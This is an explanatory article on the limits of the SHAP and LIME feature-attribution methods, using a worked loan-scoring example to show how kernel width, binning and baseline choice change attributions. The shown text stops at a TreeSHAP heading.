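# The limits of SHAP and LIME, and where to stop tracing the causes of a model's decision

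## What are SHAP, LIME and backward causal tracing?

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each assigns a number to every input, positive if it pushed the output up and negative if it pushed it down. A bank can use them to list what counted for and against a loan applicant, and a hospital to list the symptoms behind a predicted diagnosis. Backward causal tracing is an older and far more general practice. An investigator starts from an outcome, asks what caused it, then asks what caused that, and continues until there seems to be good reason to stop. Crash investigators, doctors and courts all work this way. A SHAP or LIME explanation is a very short causal trace that starts from a model's output and stops at its inputs.

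### Models, features and explanations

A machine-learning model turns inputs into an output, such as a score or a diagnosis, using a rule that a computer has worked out from past examples, called training data. Each input variable, such as an applicant's income, a word in an email or a patch of an image, is called a feature.

Some models are simple enough to read, such as a scorecard that adds up ten weights. People can observe the outputs of a black-box model but can't read how it works, either because a vendor keeps that secret or because the model is a neural network with millions of parameters, too many to follow. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer readable models where they are feasible, but add that nobody knows a readable design for many modern models, including large language models. Those models can only be explained after the fact, with methods such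 as SHAP and LIME. In their general form, these methods require only running the finished model on altered inputs and collecting its outputs.

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour as a whole, for instance by ranking the features that matter most across all applicants. A local explanation accounts for one prediction. The two can differ without either being wrong. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, points out that a feature which matters a lot overall may matter little in a particular case, and vice versa. SHAP and LIME both produce local explanations, although analysts often pool many of them to get a global picture.

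### A loan applicant

Suppose that a lender scores applicants with this formula:

score = 20 + 10A + 30B + 20AB

A is 1 if the applicant has a steady job, and B is 1 if the applicant has no missed payments on record. Each is 0 otherwise, so only four scores are possible.

| Steady job (A) | No missed payments (B) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 80 |

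The applicant has a steady job and no missed payments, and scores 80. A real lender's model would have many more features and could not be written as a one-line formula. This one is small so that a reader can check every claim about it by hand. As is usual, the applicant sees only the score.

The last term adds 20 points only for applicants who have both a steady job and a clean record, so the job is worth 10 points to someone with missed payments and 30 to someone with a clean record. Even when we know the whole formula, there is no obvious way to say how many of this applicant's 80 points are due to the job.

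### What the two methods report

SHAP would compare this applicant's prediction with a baseline, such as the average score of the lender's past applicants. It would then give one number for the steady job and one for the absence of missed payments. Each is an attribution, the number that an explanation method assigns to a feature for one prediction. Both would normally be positive here, since neither a job nor a clean record ever lowers the score. The baseline and the two attributions would add up to exactly 80.

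*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same format. The average patient has a 10% risk of some illness, and a particular patient has a 15% risk. SHAP might assign 2 percentage points to the patient's age, 4 to blood pressure and minus 1 to current medication, which add up to the 5-point difference. Software usually draws this as a waterfall chart, with one bar for each feature leading from the average risk to the patient's.

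The attributions depend on the choice of baseline, so comparing an applicant who scored 80 with the average applicant will give a different explanation from comparing them with people the lender approved. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define the baseline as the prediction one would make without knowing any of the features. In practice, this is an average prediction, and someone has to supply the data for it. Lundberg and Lee also note that the user chooses the reference value for DeepLIFT, an earlier method for neural networks.

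A LIME output would look much the same at first, with "steady job" and "no missed payments" each given a weight. The weights come from a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the black-box model and that people read in its place. LIME fits the surrogate to the black-box model's scores for many altered copies of the applicant, and the fit only has to be good for cases similar to the applicant. The weights don't have to add up to 80. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a patient for whom a model has predicted flu. The explanation lists a few symptoms, with sneezing and headache counting towards flu and the absence of fatigue counting against it.

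Lundberg and Lee showed that the two outputs have the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. This form has no separate term for the 20 points that depend on the job and the clean record together, so each method has to distribute them among the other numbers by some rule. Different rules can give different attributions for the same applicant and model.

The numbers can also be hard to understand for the people they concern. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical SHAP output for a forecast of a household's electricity use: +0.23 for a feature named "lag_1", −0.15 for "weekofyear" and +0.08 for "holiday_count". Few homeowners would see from these numbers that last week's high consumption raises the forecast, the season lowers it and a coming holiday raises it a little.

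### Origin and present use

Both methods come from the University of Washington. Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME in 2016. Their main concern was trust, because people who act on a model's predictions or decide whether to put it into service need some way to see whether it works for sensible reasons. In one demonstration, a classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of the held-out test messages, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject.

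Lundberg and Lee followed with SHAP in 2017. They applied the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, to the features of a prediction. Their framework covered six existing explanation methods, including LIME.

SHAP and LIME both remain in wide use, SHAP more so. Lukassen and colleagues describe them as the two most widely adopted methods for interpreting black-box models after the fact, but their source is a paper from 2020. Counts within particular fields give a better idea. Of the 36 medical studies reviewed in *Explainable AI in healthcare*, about 21 used SHAP and about 11 used LIME. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 language-processing specialists, eight of whom had used SHAP-based methods and seven LIME. In the review *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 22 studies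 used explanation methods, 21 of them SHAP and one LIME, with a marked rise in 2025.

In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, however, 45 of the 61 studies with some form of explanation ranked features by overall importance, while nine used SHAP and one used LIME.

SHAP and LIME are well established in lending. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that they are the after-the-fact explanation methods that credit scoring researchers study most. According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), SHAP is widely used in credit risk and money-laundering detection, whereas firms have used LIME in prototypes. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which surveyed 118 firms, found that 81% of those using AI used some explanation method. Rankings of overall feature importance were the most popular at 72%, followed by SHAP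 at 64%.

Popularity is weak evidence of quality, however. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, and 70.6% had used feature attribution, the family that includes SHAP and LIME. When asked how they chose a method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity, and only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind the method. The sample is small, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. Researchers have meanwhile turned to other approaches as well. Of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, 18% dealt with feature attribution.

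### Causes, chains and backward tracing

Under a common working definition, one thing is a cause of another if changing the first would have changed the second. The applicant would have scored 30 with missed payments, so the clean payment record is a cause of the score of 80. The model is also a cause, because the same person would have scored 60 if the lender's formula had awarded 10 points for a clean record instead of 30.

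The causes of a score have causes of their own, which form a causal chain. For example, the applicant may have paid every bill on time because they had a steady job, and had the job because the local economy was doing well and firms were hiring. Another chain runs through the lender. The model's weights come from its training data, in this case the lender's records of past loans, and those records depend on whom the lender chose to lend to, what it chose to record and what it counted as a bad loan.

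A causal graph puts all of this into one diagram, with arrows that run from causes to their direct effects:

- local economy → steady job → payment record → score
- steady job → score
- lender's choices → training data → model → score

The job appears twice because it affects the score by two routes. The formula adds points for the job itself and for a clean payment record, which the job helped the applicant keep. A list of attributions includes both the job and the payment record but doesn't show that one affected the other.

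Backward causal tracing means following the causal arrows in reverse, from effect to cause. One branch runs from the score to the payment record, then to the job and the local economy. Another runs from the score to the model, then to the training data and the lender's choices. Neither branch has a natural end. Interest rates and public spending affect the local economy, and profit targets and the law shape the lender's choices. Whoever does the tracing uses a stop-rule, often an unstated one, to decide where to end, and calls the event or condition at that point the root cause.

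This trace starts from the score, which is easy to confuse with the applicant's later conduct. A clean record raises the score because the formula includes it, but the formula can't show whether a clean record influences repayment. Padmanabhan and colleagues make the same distinction in medicine, noting that SHAP values reflect associations the model has learned and that a feature with a high value may only stand in for something nobody measured.

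### A trace that ends at the inputs

A SHAP or LIME explanation covers only a small part of the graph. It starts at the score, goes one step back to the job and the payment record, and divides credit for the score between them. It takes the model as given, so it leaves out the branch through the training data, and it never reaches the local economy.

In the loan example, the lender largely chose that end by deciding which features the model would have. If the lender added the local unemployment rate as a third feature, an attribution could assign points to the local economy, although nothing about the applicant or the economy had changed. The person who sets up the explanation also has some choice. Ribeiro and colleagues explain a text classifier by the presence or absence of words, even when the classifier itself works on long lists of numbers that stand for words, because readers can understand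 words. For images, they use patches of similar pixels instead of individual pixels. The explanation boundary is the cut in a causal graph that separates what counts as the model from what counts as its input, and choices like these determine where it falls.

Stopping at the inputs is practical. The lender has them on file, and anyone who can run the model can change them and watch the score, without a theory of the labour market. But the useful answer is sometimes an earlier cause. When Ribeiro and colleagues saw the word "Posting" in their LIME explanation, they checked the training data and found it in 22% of the messages, 99% of which belonged to the atheism class. LIME's output identified the word but not the reason it counted, which was an accident in how the messages were collected.

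Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a more serious case, in which a medical model learned to rate patients with asthma as having a lower risk of complications. An attribution of "asthma, lowers risk" would have described the model correctly. The patients had done well because hospitals usually gave them aggressive care, which the model did not account for.

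## What does LIME approximate?

LIME approximates a black-box model around one case with a weighted sum of features, and the weights are its attributions. They depend on the model, but also on how the software alters the case, which altered copies it treats as close to the original, and how many features it may keep. These choices can change an attribution's size, rank and even sign.

### The algorithm

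LIME explains a prediction in five steps.

1. It describes the case in readable terms, as a list of ones that each stand for a word or an image patch. For a table such as the lender's, a 1 means that a feature has the applicant's own value, or one close to it.
2. It makes altered copies by switching some of the ones to zeros at random. In practice it deletes words, greys out patches or replaces values in the table.
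3. It runs the black-box model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a linear formula to the recorded outputs, in which close copies count for more, and keeps only a few features.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as a minimisation:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

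L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the case, f is the black-box model and ξ(x) is the explanation. G is the family of permitted surrogate models, here linear formulas, and g is one of them. An altered copy of x is written as z in the form the model accepts and as z′ in ones and zeros. The loss L is the sum over all copies of the squared difference between the outputs of f and g, multiplied by the copy's weight πₓ(z). The weight shrinks as the distance D between x and z grows, and the kernel width σ, which many papers call the bandwidth, determines how fast. The penalty Ω limits the explanation to K features, because it is infinite if g uses more than K and zero otherwise.

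Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with the Lasso, a type of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares. According to its documentation, the LIME software now fits the weights by ridge regression, which penalises large weights slightly. By default, it picks features one at a time if the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise keeps those with the highest weights. It uses 5,000 copies for a table or a text and 1,000 for an image.

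The loan applicant's case is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that half of the lender's past applicants had a steady job and half had a clean record, so that LIME's copies include the four possible combinations equally often. At the default settings, a copy identical to the applicant has weight 1, a copy that differs in one feature has weight 0.64, and a copy that differs in both has weight 0.41. The best linear fit is then about

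12.6 + 22.2A + 42.2B

which comes to 77 for an applicant whose real score is 80. With a very narrow kernel, the two weights would approach 30 and 50, the points that this applicant would lose by losing only the job or only the clean record. If all copies counted equally, they would be 20 and 40. The payment record ranks first each time, but the value of the job varies by half, and nothing about the lender's formula has changed.

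### Bins for columns of numbers

Most tables contain quantities such as income. The software cuts each of these columns at its quartiles, so that each of four bins holds a quarter of the training data. For every copy and every feature, LIME then picks one of the four bins at random and draws a value inside it from a truncated bell curve, as *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes. The surrogate receives only a 1 if the value lies in the same bin as the original, and a 0 if it doesn't. The attribution therefore applies to a statement such as "income between 30,000 and 42,000", not to income in general.

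Two applicants whose features all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the model scores them differently. Explanations can also differ considerably between nearly identical applicants if a bin boundary separates them. LIME measures distance by counting how many features have changed bins, ignoring how far they have moved. It also draws each feature separately, so the copies lose any correlation in the real data, and the model may have to score a 19-year-old with twenty years in the same job.

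### The default kernel width

Published accounts disagree about how wide LIME's neighbourhood is by default. The documentation gives 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and the source code, in the copy at Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, computes exactly that. For a table with ten columns, the default is therefore 2.37. The other published formulas would give different values:

- 7.5, from 0.75 times the number of columns, in Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), *Explaining the Explainer*
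- 2.74, from the square root of 0.75 times the number of columns, in the same two researchers' *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*
- 0.75, whatever the number of columns, in Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), *S-LIME*
- 3.16, from the square root of the number of columns, in Kopper's *LIME and Neighborhood*, which describes the version for the programming language R

The kernel formula also varies. The code takes the square root of the exponential, so a width of 1 in the code corresponds to 1.41 in the formula of Ribeiro and colleagues. Anyone repeating an experiment needs to know which formula was used as well as the width.

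The default width is broad unless it is read as a flat 0.75. In a table where every column has bins, a copy that differs from the applicant on every feature still has a weight of 0.41, however many columns there are. A typical copy differs on three-quarters of them and has a weight of 0.51. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) concludes that the default "cannot be regarded as truly local". Garreau and von Luxburg still consider it satisfactory, because the coefficients are erratic at narrow widths and stabilize at wide ones. Both judgments are sound, because the default makes the explanation steadier but removes most of its locality.

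### A slope that changes sign

The effect of the width is easiest to see with the bins switched off, which the software allows. For a model with one feature, f(x) = x³ − x, and a case at x = 0, the true slope is −1, so a small increase in x lowers the output.

Without bins, LIME draws its samples from a normal distribution. By default it centres them on the average of the training data and not on the case, but here let both be 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Weighting these samples by the kernel leaves another normal distribution with a smaller spread, s. The slope of the best-fitting line is the average of x·f(x) divided by the average of x². For a normal distribution around zero, the average of x² is s² and the average of x⁴ is 3s⁴, so

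slope = (3s⁴ − s²) / s² = 3s² − 1

The slope is −0.97 at s = 0.1, close to the true value, and +2 at s = 1. The table gives the results for several kernel widths. All of them use the software's kernel, a plain least-squares fit and a very large number of samples. The last column, R², is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the line accounts for.

| Kernel width | Spread s | Slope | R² |
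|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 (default for one column) | 0.60 | +0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.71 | +0.50 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.89 | +1.40 | 0.34 |
| no weighting | 1.00 | +2.00 | 0.40 |

The function falls between about −0.58 and 0.58 and rises outside that range. The fitted line slopes down when the kernel is narrow and up when it is wide enough for the rise on both sides to dominate. At the default width the two effects almost exactly cancel, so the feature would seem hardly to matter. Every line in the table is the best fit for its neighbourhood, so none is miscalculated.

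The same reversal occurs with LIME itself on a trained model. Kopper fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to simulated data with a wave-shaped relationship. For one case, a kernel width of 0.08 gave a slope of −4.5, which matched the curve at that point, and a width of 2 gave +0.64. In another simulation, a feature had a slope of 5 up to a threshold and no effect beyond it. LIME recovered the right local value only at widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. Wider kernels gave an average of the two slopes, and narrower ones gave coefficients that varied widely from run to run. The range of good widths shrank when Kopper made the relationship more complicated. Kopper advises using the smallest width at which the coefficients are still stable, which an analyst would have to find by trial for each case.

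### What mathematical analysis has established

A linear model is the easiest test of an explanation method because its true weights are known. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg calculated what LIME would report for one. They used a slightly simplified version of LIME, with binned features, normally distributed data and no complexity penalty. The result is partly reassuring because each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature (the full set of slopes is the model's gradient), and features that the model ignores get zero, apart from sampling noise.

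However, the factor of proportionality differs between features. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that play no role, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. The two features have equally strong effects, but the explanation would lead a reader to think the first mattered nearly three times as much. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second coefficient vanished but the first did not. Because LIME bins the features, it can detect a feature's effect only if the feature's weighted average inside the case's bin differs from its average outside. At one particular kernel width these averages are equal, and an important feature drops out of the explanation.

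They also proved that as the number of samples grows, the surrogate's error on the prediction it is supposed to explain approaches a fixed value, which is usually not zero. The loan applicant's 77 instead of 80 is an error of this kind, and more copies would not eliminate it.

Their later paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, covers the software's default weights and practically any model. It gives a formula for the values the coefficients settle at. For wide kernels, the attribution is the model's average output over copies that stay in the case's bin, minus its average output over copies that leave it. The loan applicant's job gets a weight of 20 because copies with a job average 55 points and copies without one average 35. The clean record gets 40 because copies with one average 65 and copies without one average 25. So for tables, LIME with a wide kernel compares averages over the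 whole range of the data, and the difference can be far from the slope at the applicant's own position.

With the default weights and a linear model, the kernel width no longer affects the coefficients, so the disappearance at 0.53 seems to be a product of the simplified version. The number of bins can still make coefficients disappear. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model with ten features, evenly spread data and a case near the middle. The coefficients were clear with four bins but all fell to nearly zero with five, because the average of the middle bin equals the average of the others. For a curved model trained on wine data, the sign of one coefficient changed with the kernel width. They also found that LIME produces misleading artefacts for models that divide the data into boxes, as decision trees do.

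LIME doesn't use bins for text, and the results are somewhat better. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, showed that LIME gives large coefficients to the words that a simple decision tree depends on. For a linear model, a word's coefficient is roughly the model's weight for that word times a standard score of how characteristic the word is of the document. LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once and weights each altered copy of the document only by the share of distinct words deleted. A copy missing half of them gets a weight of about 0.50 at the default width, which is 25 in the code, where distances are multiplied by 100, and 0.25 in the paper's notation. In one example, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

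### When the neighbourhood is too small

Wide kernels can blur the local behaviour, but narrowing them does not always help. Gaudel and colleagues tested different kernel widths on a random forest that classified wines, with LIME's binning switched off. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. For the two wines whose fit they plotted, the surrogate never accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the model's outputs.

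The zeros arise because LIME draws its samples without regard to the kernel width and weights them afterwards. When the kernel is very narrow, nearly all the weight falls on the original case, and a single point does not determine a slope. The problem is worse for texts and images, where an altered copy must differ from the original by at least one word or patch.

s-LIME draws its samples from a region of the desired size and weights them equally. This works for images because a patch can be partly faded instead of removed. As the region shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's gradient instead of collapsing to zero as they do in LIME.

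Gaudel and colleagues compared the two methods with each at its best width. For an image-recognition network on a set of small photographs, the average R² was 0.84 with s-LIME and 0.55 with LIME. For a neural network trained on Compas, a dataset about criminal defendants, it was 0.79 with s-LIME and 0.31 with LIME. They also used both methods to explain a logistic regression on the same data, a simple model whose important features they knew. LIME's explanations included 52% of these features on average, and s-LIME's included all of them.

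s-LIME did little for tree-based models. A decision tree's output is constant within each of its boxes, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and a very local explanation is empty. On the Compas data, both methods reached an R² of only 0.30 for a random forest. This matters in practice because lenders and hospitals often use tree-based models for tables. Nor can s-LIME explain text models, since a word can't be partly present.

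### The limits that LIME's authors named

In the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues described two weaknesses of LIME. The first is that the readable description of the case may leave out what the model responds to. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. Similarly, an explanation that only records which words are present could not show that a text classifier reacts to word order. A narrower kernel or a larger sample would not help in either case.

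LIME's other weakness is that its surrogate is linear. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. "Why Should I Trust You?" proposes measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing the user this measure with the explanation. It also suggests using the measure to choose between linear formulas and other kinds of surrogate, but leaves that to later work.

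The software computes an R² for each explanation, but leaves it out of the standard list of features and weights. Reporting it would help readers spot some bad explanations. In the cubic example, the default slope of +0.08 has an R² of 0.01, which is too low to rely on. But R² only measures fit within a neighbourhood, so it can't be used to choose the right neighbourhood. In the same example, a width of 0.5 gives a negative slope and no weighting gives a positive one, and both have an R² of 0.40.

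Researchers disagree about how far to trust R² when choosing a kernel width. Kopper warns that an extremely narrow kernel can fit well just because it covers little more than one point. Gaudel and colleagues found that the widths with the best R² also gave the explanations that best recovered the features a model used. This supports using R² as a guide, but the evidence comes from models simple enough to have known answers, so it doesn't show that R² works for the models that most need explaining. They also found that the best width for a deep network varied by a factor of 200 across three cases, which is a good reason not to use one width for a whole dataset.

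### What the proposed repairs achieve

Several newer methods fit the model more closely. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* tested HF-LIME, which isn't restricted to straight lines, on three types of model and six kernel widths. The average error was 64.8% lower than LIME's for HF-LIME and 47.03% lower for LEMON, another variant. A more flexible surrogate should fit better almost by definition. But a single weight per feature no longer describes it completely, and that simplicity was the reason for using a surrogate.

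*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) keeps the linear form but adds an anchoring constraint, which LIME's surrogates violate. On four benchmarks, LIME's error was about 1.2 to 1.6 times that of the anchored methods at every width tested. The anchored methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000. This agrees with the theoretical result that more samples don't remove the surrogate's error at the case being explained. Running LIME for longer is therefore unlikely to fix a poor fit.

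A closer fit doesn't settle which copies should count as neighbours. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats this as a modelling assumption about which changes to the case are relevant, not just a matter of geometry. With one particular choice of weights, LIME becomes a way of computing SHAP values. The paper gives MAPLE as an example of a different choice. MAPLE takes its neighbours from the training data and weights them by how a set of decision trees groups them. Two applicants can then be close because the trees treat them alike, even if their incomes differ.

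*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows why such groupings matter. A model might use one pair of features when another feature is negative and a different pair when it is positive. For a case on the negative side, the second pair has no influence on the prediction, but LIME can still assign it importance because some of the altered copies of the case fall on the positive side. The paper's alternative, R-LOCO, divides the data into regions where features have similar importance and gives each case the importance scores of its region. It measures importance by how much worse predictions become when a model lacks a feature, so it needs the true outcomes and additional trained models. LIME only requires running the black-box model, which may be all an outside auditor can do.

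## What does SHAP approximate?

SHAP divides the gap between a prediction and a baseline among the features, crediting each with what it adds on average. The rule for dividing the gap is exact. The approximation comes from estimating the averages, which software usually has to do from a sample, and from deciding what the model would output if some features were unknown. There are several defensible ways to decide this, and the choice can change the ranking of two features or give credit to a feature that the model never uses.

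### Dividing the score

Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953. A player's Shapley value is the average of what they add when the players join one at a time, taken over every possible order. In SHAP, the players are features, and a feature joins when the software replaces its baseline value with the applicant's own.

Take the loan applicant who scores 80, and as the baseline a person with no steady job and some missed payments, who scores 20. The two features can join in two orders:

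- If the job joins first, it raises the score from 20 to 30. The clean record then raises it from 30 to 80.
- If the clean record joins first, it raises the score from 20 to 50. The job then raises it from 50 to 80.

The job adds 10 points in one order and 30 in the other, so its attribution is the average, 20. The clean record adds 50 and 30, so its attribution is 40. The two attributions add up to the 60 points between the baseline and the applicant.

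For any number of features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, S is either empty or contains only the other feature, and the share is one half in each case.

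This rule also divides the 20-point joint bonus equally between the two features, in addition to the points each adds alone, 10 for the job and 30 for the record. If a bonus depended on three features, each would get a third.

### The choice of baseline

Now suppose the baseline is a person with a steady job and missed payments, who scores 30. The applicant also has a steady job, so the job adds nothing in either order and its attribution is 0. The clean record gets all 50 points.

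The baseline can also be a group. The software then replaces each member's values for the features in S with the applicant's and averages the resulting scores. The attributions are the same as if it had explained the applicant's score against each member separately and averaged the explanations.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Steady job | No missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job, missed payments | 20 | 20 | 40 |
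| Job, missed payments | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| All four kinds of applicant, in equal numbers | 45 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| Approved applicants only | 65 | 15 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the lender approves everyone who scores at least 50, and that half of those people have a job. Everyone approved has a clean record, so a clean record doesn't distinguish this applicant, and the job now ranks first. Each row is correct for its own baseline. A reader who sees the two attributions without the baseline can't tell which comparison they describe.

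SHAP's documentation suggests using the whole training set as the background for small problems, and a single reference case or a summary of the data for larger ones. It also mentions a background of zeros, which treats an absent feature as zero. That may suit word counts, but it would compare a borrower with someone aged 0.

### What the uniqueness theorem guarantees

Much of SHAP's appeal comes from a theorem. Lundberg and Lee considered every explanation that consists of a constant plus one number for each feature present, and required three properties:

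- Local accuracy: the constant and the attributions add up to the model's output for the case.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case gets an attribution of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its attribution doesn't fall.

Only the Shapley value has all three properties. LIME's explanation of the loan applicant lacks local accuracy, since it added up to 77. As an example of consistency, suppose the lender raises the joint bonus from 20 points to 30. The job then adds 40 points instead of 30 for an applicant with a clean record, and still adds 10 for one with missed payments. Against the baseline of 20, the job's attribution rises from 20 to 25.

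Shapley's original version, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* sets out, makes it easiest to see why only one way of dividing the total meets the requirements. It requires that the shares add up to the total, that interchangeable players get equal shares, that players who never add anything get nothing, and that each player's share in a sum of two games is the sum of their shares in the two games. Any value function can be written as a weighted sum of simple games, each of which pays one point if all the members of some group are present. In each simple game, players outside the group add nothing and so get nothing, while the members are interchangeable and so split the point equally. The last requirement then fixes each player's share in the full game as the weighted sum of their shares in the simple games. The loan calculation is a sum of this kind, with 10 points for the job, 30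 for the record and 20 for the pair.

The guarantee applies only after the analyst has chosen v(S). Lundberg and Lee's theorem assumes a given way of turning a list of present and absent features into an input for the model. Two analysts who choose different ways will each get a unique answer, and the answers can conflict. The equal split of the 20 points also follows from the requirements, not from evidence about jobs or payment records.

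Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit as the Shapley value does. They told 30 people about a sickness score that is 5 with fever or a cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither, and asked them to divide the 2 points between the symptoms. The Shapley value gives each symptom 1. Another 52 people divided $5 that three men had earned through the best of their quiz scores, which were 5, 4 and 0. The Shapley shares are $3, $2 and nothing. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This supports the division rule, but participants were told what would happen if a symptom or a player were absent, whereas for most models the analyst has to specify what happens when a feature is absent.

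### From conditional expectation to background data

Most trained models can't run with a feature missing. Lundberg and Lee therefore define v(S) as a conditional expectation, the average output over cases that share the applicant's values for the features in S. Because this is hard to compute, they offer two simplifications:

v(S) = E[ f(z) | z_S ] (the definition)

≈ E over z_R of f(z_S, z_R) (if the features are independent)

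≈ f(z_S, E[z_R]) (if the model is also linear)

Here z_S stands for the known features and z_R for the absent ones. In the definition, the absent features take values that are likely given the known ones. The second line draws them from the data without regard to the known features. The third sets them to their averages, so the model needs to run only once.

These steps change the result for the loan applicant if jobs and payment records are related. Suppose that of every 100 past applicants, 40 have both a job and a clean record, 40 have neither, 10 have only a job and 10 have only a clean record. If we know only that the applicant has a job, the definition gives an expected score of 70, because 80% of past applicants with jobs have clean records. Assuming independence lowers this to 55, because only half of all past applicants have clean records. The linear version also gives 55, but when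 nothing is known about the applicant, it scores an imaginary one with half a job and half a clean record at 45, although the true average score is 48.

| How v(S) is computed | Baseline | Steady job | No missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | 48 | 14 | 18 |
| Assuming independent features | 48 | 11 | 21 |
| Assuming a linear model as well | 45 | 12.5 | 22.5 |

Every row adds up to 80, so local accuracy can't show whether an approximation is good. The top row is conditional SHAP and the middle row is interventional SHAP. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa explain in *midr* (2025) that practical implementations often use the interventional version because the conditional expectation is hard to estimate from data.

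For a linear model, interventional SHAP gives each feature its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so a feature with a weight of 3 that is 2 units above average gets 6.

### KernelSHAP and its weights

KernelSHAP estimates these attributions for any model. It uses LIME's regression with different weights. Lundberg and Lee dropped LIME's complexity penalty, kept the squared error, and showed that the regression returns exact Shapley values if it covers every copy and each copy with k of the M features present has the weight

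π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of different sets of k features. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the fitted formula to match both the baseline and the prediction exactly.

With the baseline of 20, the loan applicant's two attributions must therefore add up to 60. The two remaining copies have equal weights. The copy with only the job scores 30, and the copy with only the clean record scores 50. Attributions of 20 for the job and 40 for the clean record predict scores of 40 and 60, which are each 10 too high, but no other pair that adds up to 60 has a smaller total squared error. LIME's equally weighted fit gives the same attributions but a constant of 15 instead of 20, so it predicts 75 for the applicant instead of 80.

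The two sets of weights look very different when there are more features. For a table with ten, they are as follows.

| Features kept | LIME's default weight | KernelSHAP's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.91 | 0.1000 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.64 | 0.0014 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.45 | 0.1000 |

Unlike LIME, KernelSHAP gives the same weight to a copy of the input that keeps only one feature as to a copy that loses only one. According to the documentation of Alibi, another explanation library, this is because we learn the most about what a feature does by removing it alone or by removing everything else.

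SHAP is therefore local in the sense that it explains one prediction, but it doesn't describe how the model behaves near that case. For example, the cubic model from the discussion of LIME, f(x) = x³ − x, outputs 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1. Its average output over the data is also 0, so SHAP gives the feature an attribution of 0 at both points, even though the slope is −1 at the first and +2 at the second. Someone who wants to know what a small change would do needs a different method.

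### The cost of exact values

Exact computation requires v(S) for every set of features. A model with 10 features has 1,024 such sets, one with 20 has about a million, and one with 30 has about a billion. For each set, interventional SHAP also requires running the model once for every row of background data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* puts the practical limit at about 20 features.

Beyond that, software evaluates only a sample of the sets. By default, SHAP's KernelSHAP evaluates 2M + 2,048 sets for M features, which covers every set for 11 features but only 0.2% of them for 20. The R package kernelshap computes exact values for up to eight features and uses a nearly exact mixture of calculation and sampling for more, according to its manual page, *Kernel SHAP*.

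Another approach is to sample the orders in which features join. According to the documentation for SHAP's permutation method, one order and its reverse are enough to compute exact Shapley values if the model has no interactions among three or more features. The lender's formula meets this condition because it has only two features, which can join in only two orders. For other models, the software averages over many random orders.

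Since version 0.47, SHAP's KernelSHAP has also kept only ten features by default. If the model has more, those ten share the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline, and the rest get zero. A reader could easily mistake such a zero for evidence that the model ignores the feature.

### TreeSHAP

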